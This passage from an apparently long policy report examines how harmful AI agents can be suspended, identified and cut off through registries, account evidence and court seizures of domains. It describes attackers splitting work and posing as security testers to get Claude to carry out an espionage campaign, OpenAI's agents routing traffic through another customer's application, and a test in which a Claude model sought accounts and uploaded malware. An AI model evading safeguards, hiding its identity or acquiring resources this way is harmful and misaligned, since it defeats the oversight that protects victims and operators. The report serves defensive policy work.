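| State | What it means | Who could make the change | What a service should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | A record exists, but nobody has approved the agent yet | Operator | Refuse it |
| Active | The agent is in good standing | Registry or issuer, after checks | Consider its requests |
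| Suspended | Somebody has temporarily withdrawn its standing | Operator, registry or issuer | Refuse new requests and keep the record |
| Retired | The agent has permanently stopped work | Operator or registry | Refuse it and keep the history |

Designs differ on who can make these changes. In *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed registry, an owner can delete an agent's entry. The registry can also deactivate the agent if its checkers find malicious behaviour or if it confirms a report of misconduct. Sample code in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) lets only authorised issuers suspend an agent, and uses this test:

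*agent passes = status is active, and registration has not expired, and issuer is still authorised*

The last condition gives the registry a second, much less selective way to suspend agents. If the registry withdraws an issuer's authorisation, every agent that issuer registered fails the test at once, including the harmless ones.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's cloud that automatically demotes an agent when its test scores fall too low. When retiring an agent, the registry allows a grace period and waits for traffic to drain before shutting the agent down. This delay suits an old version of a customer-service agent, but a harmful agent should be suspended before this process begins.

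Services can learn about a suspension the same way they learn about a revoked token, by querying the registry, downloading a status list or receiving a notice. Removing the agent from a public directory isn't enough, because services that already deal with it may never look there again. Xu therefore treats finding an agent and verifying it before use as separate steps.

South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other services after its current credentials are revoked, which could let it regain access. The registry therefore has to notify credential issuers not to give the agent new ones. For permanent removal, the draft SCIM extension would let a company delete the agent's record and pass the deletion on to all its connected services.

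### When three of five services check the registry

In this invented example, an agent advertises holiday flats that don't exist. It posts adverts on four websites and collects deposits through one payment company. Each website brings in five victims a day, who pay $300 each, so the agent takes $6,000 a day. The registry then suspends the agent's identity. Three of these five services check the registry, and the websites among them take down the agent's adverts.

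| Which services check | Websites still showing adverts | Deposits per day after suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company before every payment, and two websites | 2 | $0 |
| Payment company only when somebody opens an account, and two websites | 2 | $3,000 |
| Three websites | 1 | $1,500 |

Which services check, and when, matters more than how many do. The agent can use one website in place of another, so each one that doesn't check leaves part of the fraud running, and the agent could move more of its adverts there. It can't collect deposits without the payment company, so a check on every payment stops the income even though two websites still show the adverts. If the payment company instead relied on a list it downloaded hourly, the agent could take about $125 more before the next download.

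A check at sign-up doesn't stop an agent that already has an account. For a suspension to work on existing accounts, the payment company has to either recheck the agent's identity later or link the account to that identity and close it when notified of the suspension.

### If the agent stops identifying itself

The example assumes that the agent keeps presenting its identity. If the three services refuse suspended agents but accept agents with no identity, the operator can remove the identifier, and the services will treat the agent like one that never registered. The fraud then returns to $6,000 a day.

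The main objection to relying on agent identities is that a suspended agent can carry on without one, and most services would allow this. Chan and colleagues themselves recommend that services keep admitting unidentified agents while the idea is still experimental. Many services also deal with people and ordinary software, so they can't demand an agent identity from every visitor. Reid and colleagues note that an undeclared agent may use the website meant for human customers, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the tests meant to keep them out.

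The objection is weaker for services where an unidentified agent could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs for large financial transactions and for services that contact people, such as phone companies. Governments could make this compulsory. Banks would gain less from the requirement than services that accept strangers, because banks already identify their customers and can close their accounts. But IDs would let a bank stop one agent without freezing all of the operator's accounts, although the bank would still have to recognise an agent that claimed to be the customer.

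Liability could give other services a reason to demand identities, because a website that had to compensate victims of unidentified agents would probably be more careful about admitting them. This is still mostly a proposal. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Services could also make an identity worth having by letting identified agents make more requests or skip the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way. Chan and colleagues recount that browsers and search engines promoted them until they became normal, without a central authority enforcing them.

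These benefits would matter much less to a scammer who can get another identity for free than to an honest company that wants to keep using a service for years. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind them. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so losing one identity there would hardly be a punishment.

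Suspension is therefore most promising when the operator is honest but the agent has malfunctioned or been hijacked. The photographer has no reason to hide her agent's identity, and if the program attaches the identifier automatically, instructions hidden in an email can't easily remove it. However, Otsuka and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid, so services will keep accepting it until somebody notices the bad behaviour and reports it.

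### Who loses privacy or access

An identifier that works everywhere also makes an agent easy to track. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which companies use to follow people between websites. A personal agent that runs for years could reveal a lot about its user's habits, even if its identity doesn't include the user's name. Attackers could use this information to choose valuable targets, and governments could force companies to reveal who runs particular agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that a loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

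Cryptography can let an agent prove, for example, that it has permission to see a medical record without revealing which agent it is. For suspension to work, the agent would also have to prove that it wasn't suspended. Otsuka and colleagues warn that such proofs hide the contents of a credential but not the pattern of checks. A log of when each service verified an agent could still show what a company's agents were doing.

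Identity requirements can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A hobbyist running an agent at home may have nobody to issue its credentials, whereas a large company can pay staff to manage them. Chan and colleagues warn that if services required IDs, hobbyists might have to rent agents from companies unless they had a simple way to get IDs. Strict rules can also make agents harder to supervise. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees who move work to channels their company doesn't monitor after their useful but unapproved agents lose access to its systems.

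These drawbacks are a good reason to require identities only where the danger justifies it. An agent that reads a public timetable shouldn't need one, but an agent that phones thousands of strangers probably should.

### No widely trusted issuer

Even a service that wanted to require agent identities would have to decide which issuers to trust. Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that no widely trusted issuer existed. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. South warns that if each vendor develops its own system, an agent may need dozens of identities.

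Verifiable credentials don't solve this problem, because a valid signature only helps if the service trusts whoever signed it. They also make suspension harder if no central provider stays in contact with every service that might check them. Reid and colleagues say current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for long-running agents.

The closest precedent for issuing identities to agents is Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites automatically. But those certificates only show that somebody controls a domain name, which software can verify in seconds. An issuer that linked agents to real people would have to check documents or other evidence, and somebody would have to investigate complaints before suspending an agent.

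The issuer would also have to do those checks properly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an issuer, but none had taken on the task. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up registered agents. This could give China a common registry, but services elsewhere would still have to decide whether to trust its records.

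## Linking accounts and credentials to a particular agent

Without a common registry of agents, a company that finds a harmful account has to work out from other evidence who or what is using it. How much the company needs to know depends on what it wants to cut off.

### Four questions about a harmful account

Suppose a print lab notices that somebody is using the photographer's account to download other customers' pictures. An investigator could ask four questions:

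1. Was it an AI, or was it a person or an ordinary program?
2. If it was an AI agent, which running agent was it?
3. Which model was the agent using?
4. Which operator runs the agent?

Answering one of the four questions may not help answer the others. Knowing that the agent used Claude, for example, still leaves millions of possible operators. But the lab can block the account without answering any of the questions, because it controls the account and can see the harm. Hugging Face revoked its stolen credentials in July 2026 before it knew whose agents were using them.

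| Cut-off | What somebody should establish first |
|---|---|
| Revoke a credential or block one account | That the harm is coming through it |
| Enforce a rule against AI agents | That an AI made the requests |
| Stop one process or suspend one agent's identity | Which running agent did the harm |
| Withdraw a model from all its users | Which model it was, and that the fault lies in the model rather than in one operator's instructions |
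| Freeze an operator's money or close its other accounts | Which operator it was, and that the operator is responsible and not a victim |

The lab could therefore block the account immediately and work out who the operator is later. It would need much better evidence before asking a bank to freeze the photographer's money, because she may know nothing about the downloads.

### What each kind of evidence can show

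The model provider's logs are often the best place to start, because they show which account called which model and when. Investigators can match details in these logs to events elsewhere. If the intruder ran an unusual command on the lab's server at 14:03, the provider could search for an account whose model wrote that command a few seconds earlier. But somebody has to ask the right provider to search. There are no provider logs if the operator runs a published model on its own hardware, and if it buys access through a reseller, the logs may identify only the reseller.

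Payment details can link accounts to each other and to an operator. Ten accounts that pay with the same card are probably connected, but the connection may only be an employer that pays for all its staff. If the card was stolen, it leads investigators to its owner instead of the operator.

A reused credential is usually stronger evidence. API keys are long and random, so two people with the same key did not generate it independently. A match is much weaker evidence if the key has leaked, so investigators should look for several matches, like those they found after the Hugging Face attack.

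Network addresses show which computer or connection a request came from, and a cloud company can usually identify who was renting the computer. But a whole office may share one address, and attackers can send their traffic through other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did with a Modal customer's application.

Timing and behaviour can help distinguish people from software. Nobody can type several requests a second or work for four days without sleep. Ordinary programs can also send requests that quickly and run for that long, so these signs alone do not show that an AI was involved. A sensible response to an unexpected error message within seconds is stronger evidence. An operator can hide the agent's speed by adding pauses, but this slows the agent down.

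Investigators can also try to identify the model from its output. They collect text or code from known models, measure patterns such as word choice and formatting, and look for the closest match. Even a perfect match would identify only the model, not the particular agent. These fingerprints are also easy to disturb, because the operator can tell the model to write differently or have another model rewrite the result. An agent that mostly clicks buttons leaves little text to compare. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to an agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, and that changing an agent's settings can alter its behaviour.

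### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic used several of these kinds of evidence against a group using its model, Claude, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

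At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second. The agents read far more data than they wrote, which suggested that they were analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic considers the request rate proof that the model was working autonomously, and the rate certainly rules out a person typing each request. Anthropic already knew from its logs that Claude was involved, so the timing helped instead in judging how closely people were directing it.

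Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and took ten days to map it, banning accounts as it identified them. Agents work faster than that. In another example, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. An account that Anthropic found only on the tenth day would have had time for 40 such jobs, even at six hours each. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so the full response time may have been much longer than ten days. Anthropic also doesn't say how many accounts it banned.

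Banning accounts one at a time limits the harm sooner but warns the operator that somebody is investigating. Waiting to ban them all at once would give less warning but let the attack continue. Intruders were already inside several organisations, so Anthropic had good reason not to wait.

The attackers had made the accounts hard to recognise. They split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and told Claude they worked for real security companies and were testing defences. They also relied mostly on freely available security tools. Security testers use the same tools and make similar requests, so any check for such requests will also flag some genuine testers.

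Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out its evidence. Anthropic could ban the accounts without identifying the group, but a government would need to identify it to impose sanctions. The bans did not remove the attackers' access to victims' systems. In the database example, Claude had created a new user account inside the victim's system, and the attackers appear to have handed some of their access to other teams. Only the victims could remove that access, so it was important for Anthropic to notify them.

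### Shared and borrowed credentials

Logs are much less useful if several agents share a credential. If a studio runs 20 agents on one API key and one of them starts sending spam, the model provider's logs identify only the studio. The studio can tell which agent sent the spam only if it kept its own record of each agent's calls.

Giving each agent its own key would fix this, but the studio would have more keys to manage. Large companies already have many. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of corporate systems in which software identities outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1.

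A separate key may not identify a single running agent, because the operator can copy the agent and its key and run the copies at the same time. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a rule of one copy per identity without tying the identity to particular hardware.

Borrowed credentials also make it hard to tell who used an account. If the photographer's agent signs in with her password, the lab's records don't show whether she, her agent or a thief downloaded the pictures. A delegation token that identifies both her and her agent avoids this for a single agent, but Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a longer chain, in which her agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third.

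### How many agents identify themselves

Websites could identify agents more easily if agents announced themselves. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a short label with the browser's name and version, and an agent can identify itself the same way. Because any program can send a false label, some developers also publish the network addresses their agents use, so that a website can check where a request came from. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake.

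*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose about them. The categories below measure different things, so their counts don't add up to 30.

| Practice | Agents |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Stable user-agent string and published network addresses | 7 |
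| Label resembling the Chrome browser's, with a home or local network address | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT agent) |

Some developers advertise their agents' ability to pass for human users. Browser Use, for example, says its agent gets past systems meant to block bots and browses "like a human".

These figures describe the agents as of 31 December 2025 and may overstate or understate how many identify themselves in practice. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the index relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

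A website can recognise an agent that signs its requests or uses published addresses. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that websites can no longer distinguish people, legitimate agents and bots that copy content, which is too sweeping in general but fair for the agents that imitate Chrome. A platform's signature or an honest label usually doesn't identify the customer, though. Knowing the model doesn't narrow the search much either, because nearly all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

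### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon has twice objected to how Perplexity, an AI search company, shopped in its store. In November 2024, Amazon discovered that Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' orders through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Each order was therefore linked to Perplexity rather than to the customer. Amazon says that Perplexity agreed to stop.

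Perplexity's Comet browser, released in 2025, created the opposite problem. Its AI assistant shops through the customer's own Amazon account, which identifies the customer but doesn't show that an agent is involved. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

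Amazon later alleged that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's, although it said in its letter that it had identified such activity by early August 2025. Both statements could be true if Amazon knew that Comet was visiting the store but couldn't pick out every visit, which it would need to do to block the agent without blocking ordinary customers.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

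On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

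The ruling shows that identifying the software and its developer may not settle who is legally responsible for a visit. But the judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. They did not decide what would happen if an agent's own servers contacted a website, and they left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026), a legal writer at FindLaw. The court left the August ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The earlier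 rulings concerned only the temporary injunction, so they had not settled whether Perplexity was liable.

Amazon had also started blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing. But people who sent Muse to the store saw a message about an unauthorised AI agent, so Amazon evidently had another way to recognise at least some of Muse's visits.

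### When most flagged accounts are innocent

A company that has to recognise harmful agents by their behaviour will make mistakes, and when harmful accounts are rare, even a very accurate test can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a model provider has a million accounts, of which harmful agents use 10. Its test flags 99% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. That means it flags about 10 harmful accounts and 1,000 innocent ones:

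*share of flagged accounts that are harmful = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) = about 1%*

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 100 innocent customers for each harmful agent, and some of those customers might struggle to get their accounts back.

The provider could instead act only when a second signal also points to the account. This helps more when the second signal is accurate and independent of the first, so that an account wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent accounts to be flagged by the second.

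| What the provider requires | Harmful accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both signals, independent and equally accurate | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Both signals, independent, but the second catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Both signals, but the second also flags half of the innocent accounts that the first flagged | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

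Adding an independent second signal of the same quality removes nearly all the false alarms and misses very few additional harmful accounts. Even a much weaker independent signal helps a lot. A second signal that makes the same mistakes as the first is almost useless, even if it looks accurate on its own.

Independent signals can be hard to find. A provider might look for rapid requests and hacking tools, but a genuine security tester could trigger both signals. Payment with a card reported stolen would be a better second signal, because genuine testers rarely use stolen cards.

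Investigators can get a similar improvement by starting with fewer accounts. Suppose they learn from a victim's records that the attackers used a particular group of servers. Suppose also that only 1,000 of the provider's accounts have connected from those servers, including all 10 harmful ones. The first test would then flag about 10 harmful accounts and one innocent one.

Reducing false alarms also saves time. If a person needs ten minutes to check each account, checking the 1,010 accounts flagged by the first signal would take 168 hours, compared with less than two hours for the 11 flagged by two good signals. But if the second signal takes days to arrive, as a report of a stolen card might, the provider should act sooner, for example by temporarily limiting how many requests the flagged accounts can make. This would slow a harmful agent without completely cutting off innocent customers.

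## Court-ordered seizure of domains and servers

A court can take a website or server away from its holder even if nobody knows who the holder is. The order goes to the companies that keep the site online, which are usually much easier to find than the person or agent using it. Those companies may also have the holder's contact or payment details, so a seizure can help identify them.

### How a seizure works

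Suppose somebody runs a fake print shop at a .com address. They bought the domain name from a company called a registrar, and a registry, which keeps the master list of names ending in .com, recorded the sale. When a customer types in the name, their computer looks up the numerical address of the shop's server. Seizing the name lets an authority change the address that the lookup returns and send customers somewhere else. The shop's server keeps running, and anyone who knows its numerical address can still connect to it.

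In the US, prosecutors can seize domains as part of a criminal investigation, or a harmed company can bring a civil suit. In one such suit, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a network of infected devices that someone else controls) of more than ten million devices, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025).

1. Google filed a complaint against 25 unnamed defendants under anti-hacking and racketeering laws, with a list of domains.
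2. It asked the judge for a temporary restraining order, under seal and without notifying the defendants. A warning would have given them time to move the botnet.
3. The judge granted the order on 30 May 2025 and extended it a week later.
4. The judge then issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer. Google had shown that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that both the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured an injunction.
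5. Google could serve the injunction on companies that hosted or supported the domains. It could ask them to block traffic, disable servers and keep records that might identify the defendants, without warning the defendants first.
6. Google could notify the defendants by email and by publishing the documents on a website, because ordinary delivery would have been futile.

In other cases the order goes to the registrar or registry. JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) describes an order requiring registrars to put lookalike domains on hold, which stops them working, and to block transfers until the domains expired. A registry can also redirect a domain to a sinkhole, a server run by the police or the company that sued. The sinkhole records which computers try to connect, which can help investigators find infected machines. Redirection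 takes time to reach every computer because computers temporarily save the results of earlier lookups.

Unknown defendants can still contest the case. In one of Google's earlier botnet cases, a court issued a restraining order in December 2021 and entered a default against two men who hadn't responded. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* reports that the judge cancelled the default when they appeared and argued that they had a defence. Google later won a permanent injunction after they failed to cooperate in exchanging evidence.

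### Who has to obey, and where

An injunction binds the defendants and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. A court's power over a registrar that has done nothing wrong is less clear. The BadBox injunction lets Google ask the hosting companies for their "best efforts". In another case, according to the US District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order*, the judge wanted a written explanation of the court's authority over the registrar Namecheap before ruling. The judge then granted part of the plaintiffs' request.

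American courts have unusual reach over domains because the registries for .com, .net and .org are in Virginia. A court there can order the registry to redirect a .com name even if the name's owner and registrar are abroad. Microsoft has also used the registries' location to argue that a Virginia court can hear its cases against foreign defendants.

The position is different for many other domain endings. Microsoft noted in one complaint that the registrar for the defendants' .ca domains was in Germany. An American judge generally can't compel a foreign company with no American presence, so Microsoft would need that company's voluntary help or an order from a court with power over it. The same applies to a server in a foreign data centre.

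Redirecting a domain leaves malware on the server, but authorities with access to the server can remove it. In November 2026, US authorities removed Gootloader, malware that they blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers. They also seized US domains used in the attacks, according to Phillips (2026) in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*.

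### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used a seizure against a group that stole access to AI models. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used API keys stolen from customers to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. It resold the access to people who made abusive images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. People rather than autonomous agents ran the scheme, but an operator who ran agents on stolen keys would cause a model provider much the same problem.

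| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovered the abuse and revoked a stolen key, but more stolen keys soon appeared |
| September 2024 | The group's known use of the stolen keys ended |
| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia |
| By 10 January 2025 | A judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website, and the court made the filings public |
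| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft named four defendants |

The filing date and the January disclosure come from Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft filed its suit almost five months after discovering the abuse.

Replacing the keys did more to stop the abuse than seizing the website. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) says that the group would have kept using the stolen keys after September, about three months before the suit, if Microsoft hadn't invalidated and replaced them, and that it would probably resume if it got more keys. Microsoft has since claimed, in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, that the operation "severed the group's revenue streams", but the complaint better supports the claim that replacing the keys was effective.

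The seizure was more useful for finding out who was involved. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the website would help Microsoft gather evidence about the people behind the scheme and how they made money. When the court unsealed the case, members of the group began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were. Microsoft reports in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that its lawyers received emails from suspected members blaming one another. Somebody also posted the lawyers' personal information online.

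Microsoft said these tips helped it name the four defendants, who lived in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Accusations like these need checking because each suspect has a reason to blame someone else. Microsoft has not publicly given an example of evidence from the seized website, so it may have learned more from the publicity than from the seizure.

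### How quickly paid attack services came back

The best evidence on how long the effects of seizures last comes from booters, services like vDOS that flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Customers pay as little as a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of booter seizures.

Some of the researchers worked with the police, who redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted. This let them count visits directly. The researchers also checked booters' websites every Monday and watched their Telegram channels for new addresses.

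| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already come back from the first, so the police were mostly dealing with operators who had shown they would persist. Some operators kept spare domains ready, while others bought one after the seizure, usually with a nearly identical name. The share of seized domains registered in the US fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, which suggests that some operators were moving to domains that American courts could not easily seize, although the second wave included only 13 domains.

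After the first wave of seizures, sites that reopened on new domains got 80–90% fewer visits than they had on their old ones, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks.

| Source of weekly attack counts | Before first wave | After first wave | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers run by Cambridge researchers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
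| Decoy servers in the AmpPot project | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Alerts from Netscout customers, for the type of attack most associated with booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The last column comes from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical models. The four sources count attacks differently, but all show a statistically significant fall after the first wave, and none shows one after the second. Vu and colleagues warn that even the first fall may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. They suggest that new booters may have replaced the lost ones, or customers may have switched services or methods. Two major booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

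The seizures did persuade some operators to quit. Of the 23 booters that didn't return after the first wave, two openly gave up and offered their domains and code for sale. Users of a popular hacking forum also expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier. But the police had also made arrests, bought warning adverts and set up fake booters, so these effects can't be attributed to the seizures alone.

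Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 authorities seized the domains of NightmareStresser, one of the world's longest-running DDoS-for-hire services, as part of a continuing crackdown.

### Lumma and Tycoon 2FA

In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners acted against Lumma, malware that criminals rented to steal passwords, card details and cryptocurrency. Lumma had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in about two months. Microsoft filed suit in Georgia on 13 May and obtained an order covering about 2,300 domains, as its *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes. The company redirected more than 1,300 of these to its own servers. The Justice Department took down Lumma's central control panel, while Europol and Japan's cybercrime centre pursued servers in Europe and Asia.

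One round of seizures was not enough to stop Lumma permanently. In its list of operations, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft describes the disruption of Lumma as ongoing and says that an automated programme now keeps up the pressure to prevent it from rebuilding. SecurityWeek was too optimistic about how long the effect would last when it wrote at the time that the operation "effectively destroys" Lumma's infrastructure.

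Tycoon 2FA was a phishing service that automated the theft of login sessions, including those protected by a second check such as a code sent to the user's phone. By mid-2025 it accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. In early March 2026, Europol and Microsoft announced the seizure of 330 of its domains, with help from authorities in six countries.

SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike found Tycoon2FA activity fell to about 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then soon returned to normal. If it had recovered fully on the third day, the operation would have prevented only about a day and a half's worth of phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tycoon2FA Phishing Service Resumes Activity Post-Takedown* adds that CrowdStrike saw at least 30 suspected incidents between 4 and 6 March, and that the operators kept using websites they had broken into. CrowdStrike could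 measure only the activity it could see, but even as rough estimates, these figures are hard to reconcile with lasting damage to the service.

These services were likely to recover quickly because their operators were still at large, new domains were cheap, and customers could learn the new addresses through chat channels. Seizures can work better when they take something harder to rebuild. Storm-1152 had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, though the company combined the seizure with better detection of fake accounts.

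### Keeping up with new domains

If an operator can open a new site in two hours, filing a new lawsuit for each one is too slow. The BadBox injunction lets Google ask the judge to add domains to the existing order. In some of Microsoft's cases, a court-appointed monitor oversees further seizures. A monitor supervised Microsoft's case against a Chinese espionage group from December 2021 until June 2025, so the company could keep acting against new domains during that time.

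Microsoft can sometimes block domains before anyone registers them. Some malware uses a formula to generate a long list of backup addresses, in case its usual ones stop working. Microsoft worked out the formula used by a botnet called Necurs, then predicted and blocked more than six million future domains.

Seizing addresses in advance wouldn't work against an agent that chose new ones as it went along. A fixed program has to find its operator using rules written in advance, which investigators can copy. An agent could instead read a chat channel, search the web or try an unfamiliar service. Investigators would have to find each new address after the agent started using it, unless they could read its instructions or its messages to other agents.

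### Services that other people use too

Many agents don't need their own domain. They can leave messages in a shared document, store files in a cloud account or post on a public website. Suppose a group of agents coordinates through one account at a storage service with a million customers. Seizing the service's domain would cut off all the other customers along with the agents, and the agents could move to another service within minutes. Closing the one account would be much better.

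Storm-2139 had its own domain, but it also kept a page on a public site where anyone can post text and some of its code on GitHub. In its amended complaint, Microsoft asked the court to secure the group's domain by name, but not the public site's. Microsoft had the code taken offline at GitHub, as TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reports, without affecting the millions of other projects there.

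Cloudflare took the same approach with Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit that ran some of its code on Cloudflare's hosting service. Cloudflare removed the projects that supported the kit while Microsoft seized the domains through the courts. The Justice Department (2024) seized two domains connected to a Russian network of AI-assisted fake accounts and searched 968 social media accounts, without needing to shut down the social network that hosted them.

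Courts sometimes seize domains that innocent people also use. The BadBox injunction requires hosts to move any unrelated content to new domains and tell its owners. That is better than deleting it, but a small business could still lose customers who follow old links or don't trust the new address.

Closing individual accounts avoids most of this harm, but someone has to find every account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package server, exposed accounts and another company's cloud application, so seizing a single domain would not have stopped them.

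### What a seizure would do to different agents

| How the agent works | What a court could seize | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on one server, with no copy or backup elsewhere | The server | Stops it, and preserves its logs and credentials as evidence |
| Gets new instructions only from one fixed address | The domain | Cuts it off from its operator, though it may continue its last task |
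| Runs a scam website that customers have to find | The domain | Slows it for hours or days, and loses it some customers |
| Looks for victims itself and works through public services | Little or nothing | Hardly affects it; providers have to close its accounts |
| Works for an operator who has hidden their name | The domain, server and related records | May expose the operator, even if the agent keeps running |

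The first row is the most promising case but also the least likely with a malicious operator who expects trouble. Copying an agent's program and settings to a second server is easy. Losing a server might still be a setback if it held the only copy of the agent's records or credentials.

Seizing domains would be most useful against agents that depend on being easy to find, such as those selling fake holidays. Repeated seizures could take away much of such an agent's traffic, as they did with the booters. They would do much less against an agent that contacts its victims by email or breaks into their computers, because it can use a different address each time.

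Like a sanctions listing, a court order is unlikely to arrive in time to stop a single fast attack. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 took months to prepare. An investigator could move faster by using an order that already covers the operator, or by persuading a hosting company to enforce its own terms. A seizure would come later, to identify the operator and keep them from reusing the same infrastructure.

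## How hard it is for an agent to replace what it has lost

Cutting off an agent's accounts works for long only if the agent can't soon replace them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a test in which one of its AI models, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get accounts for itself, failed to get money for a phone number, and then uploaded malware to the public internet.

### The phone number that Claude couldn't pay for

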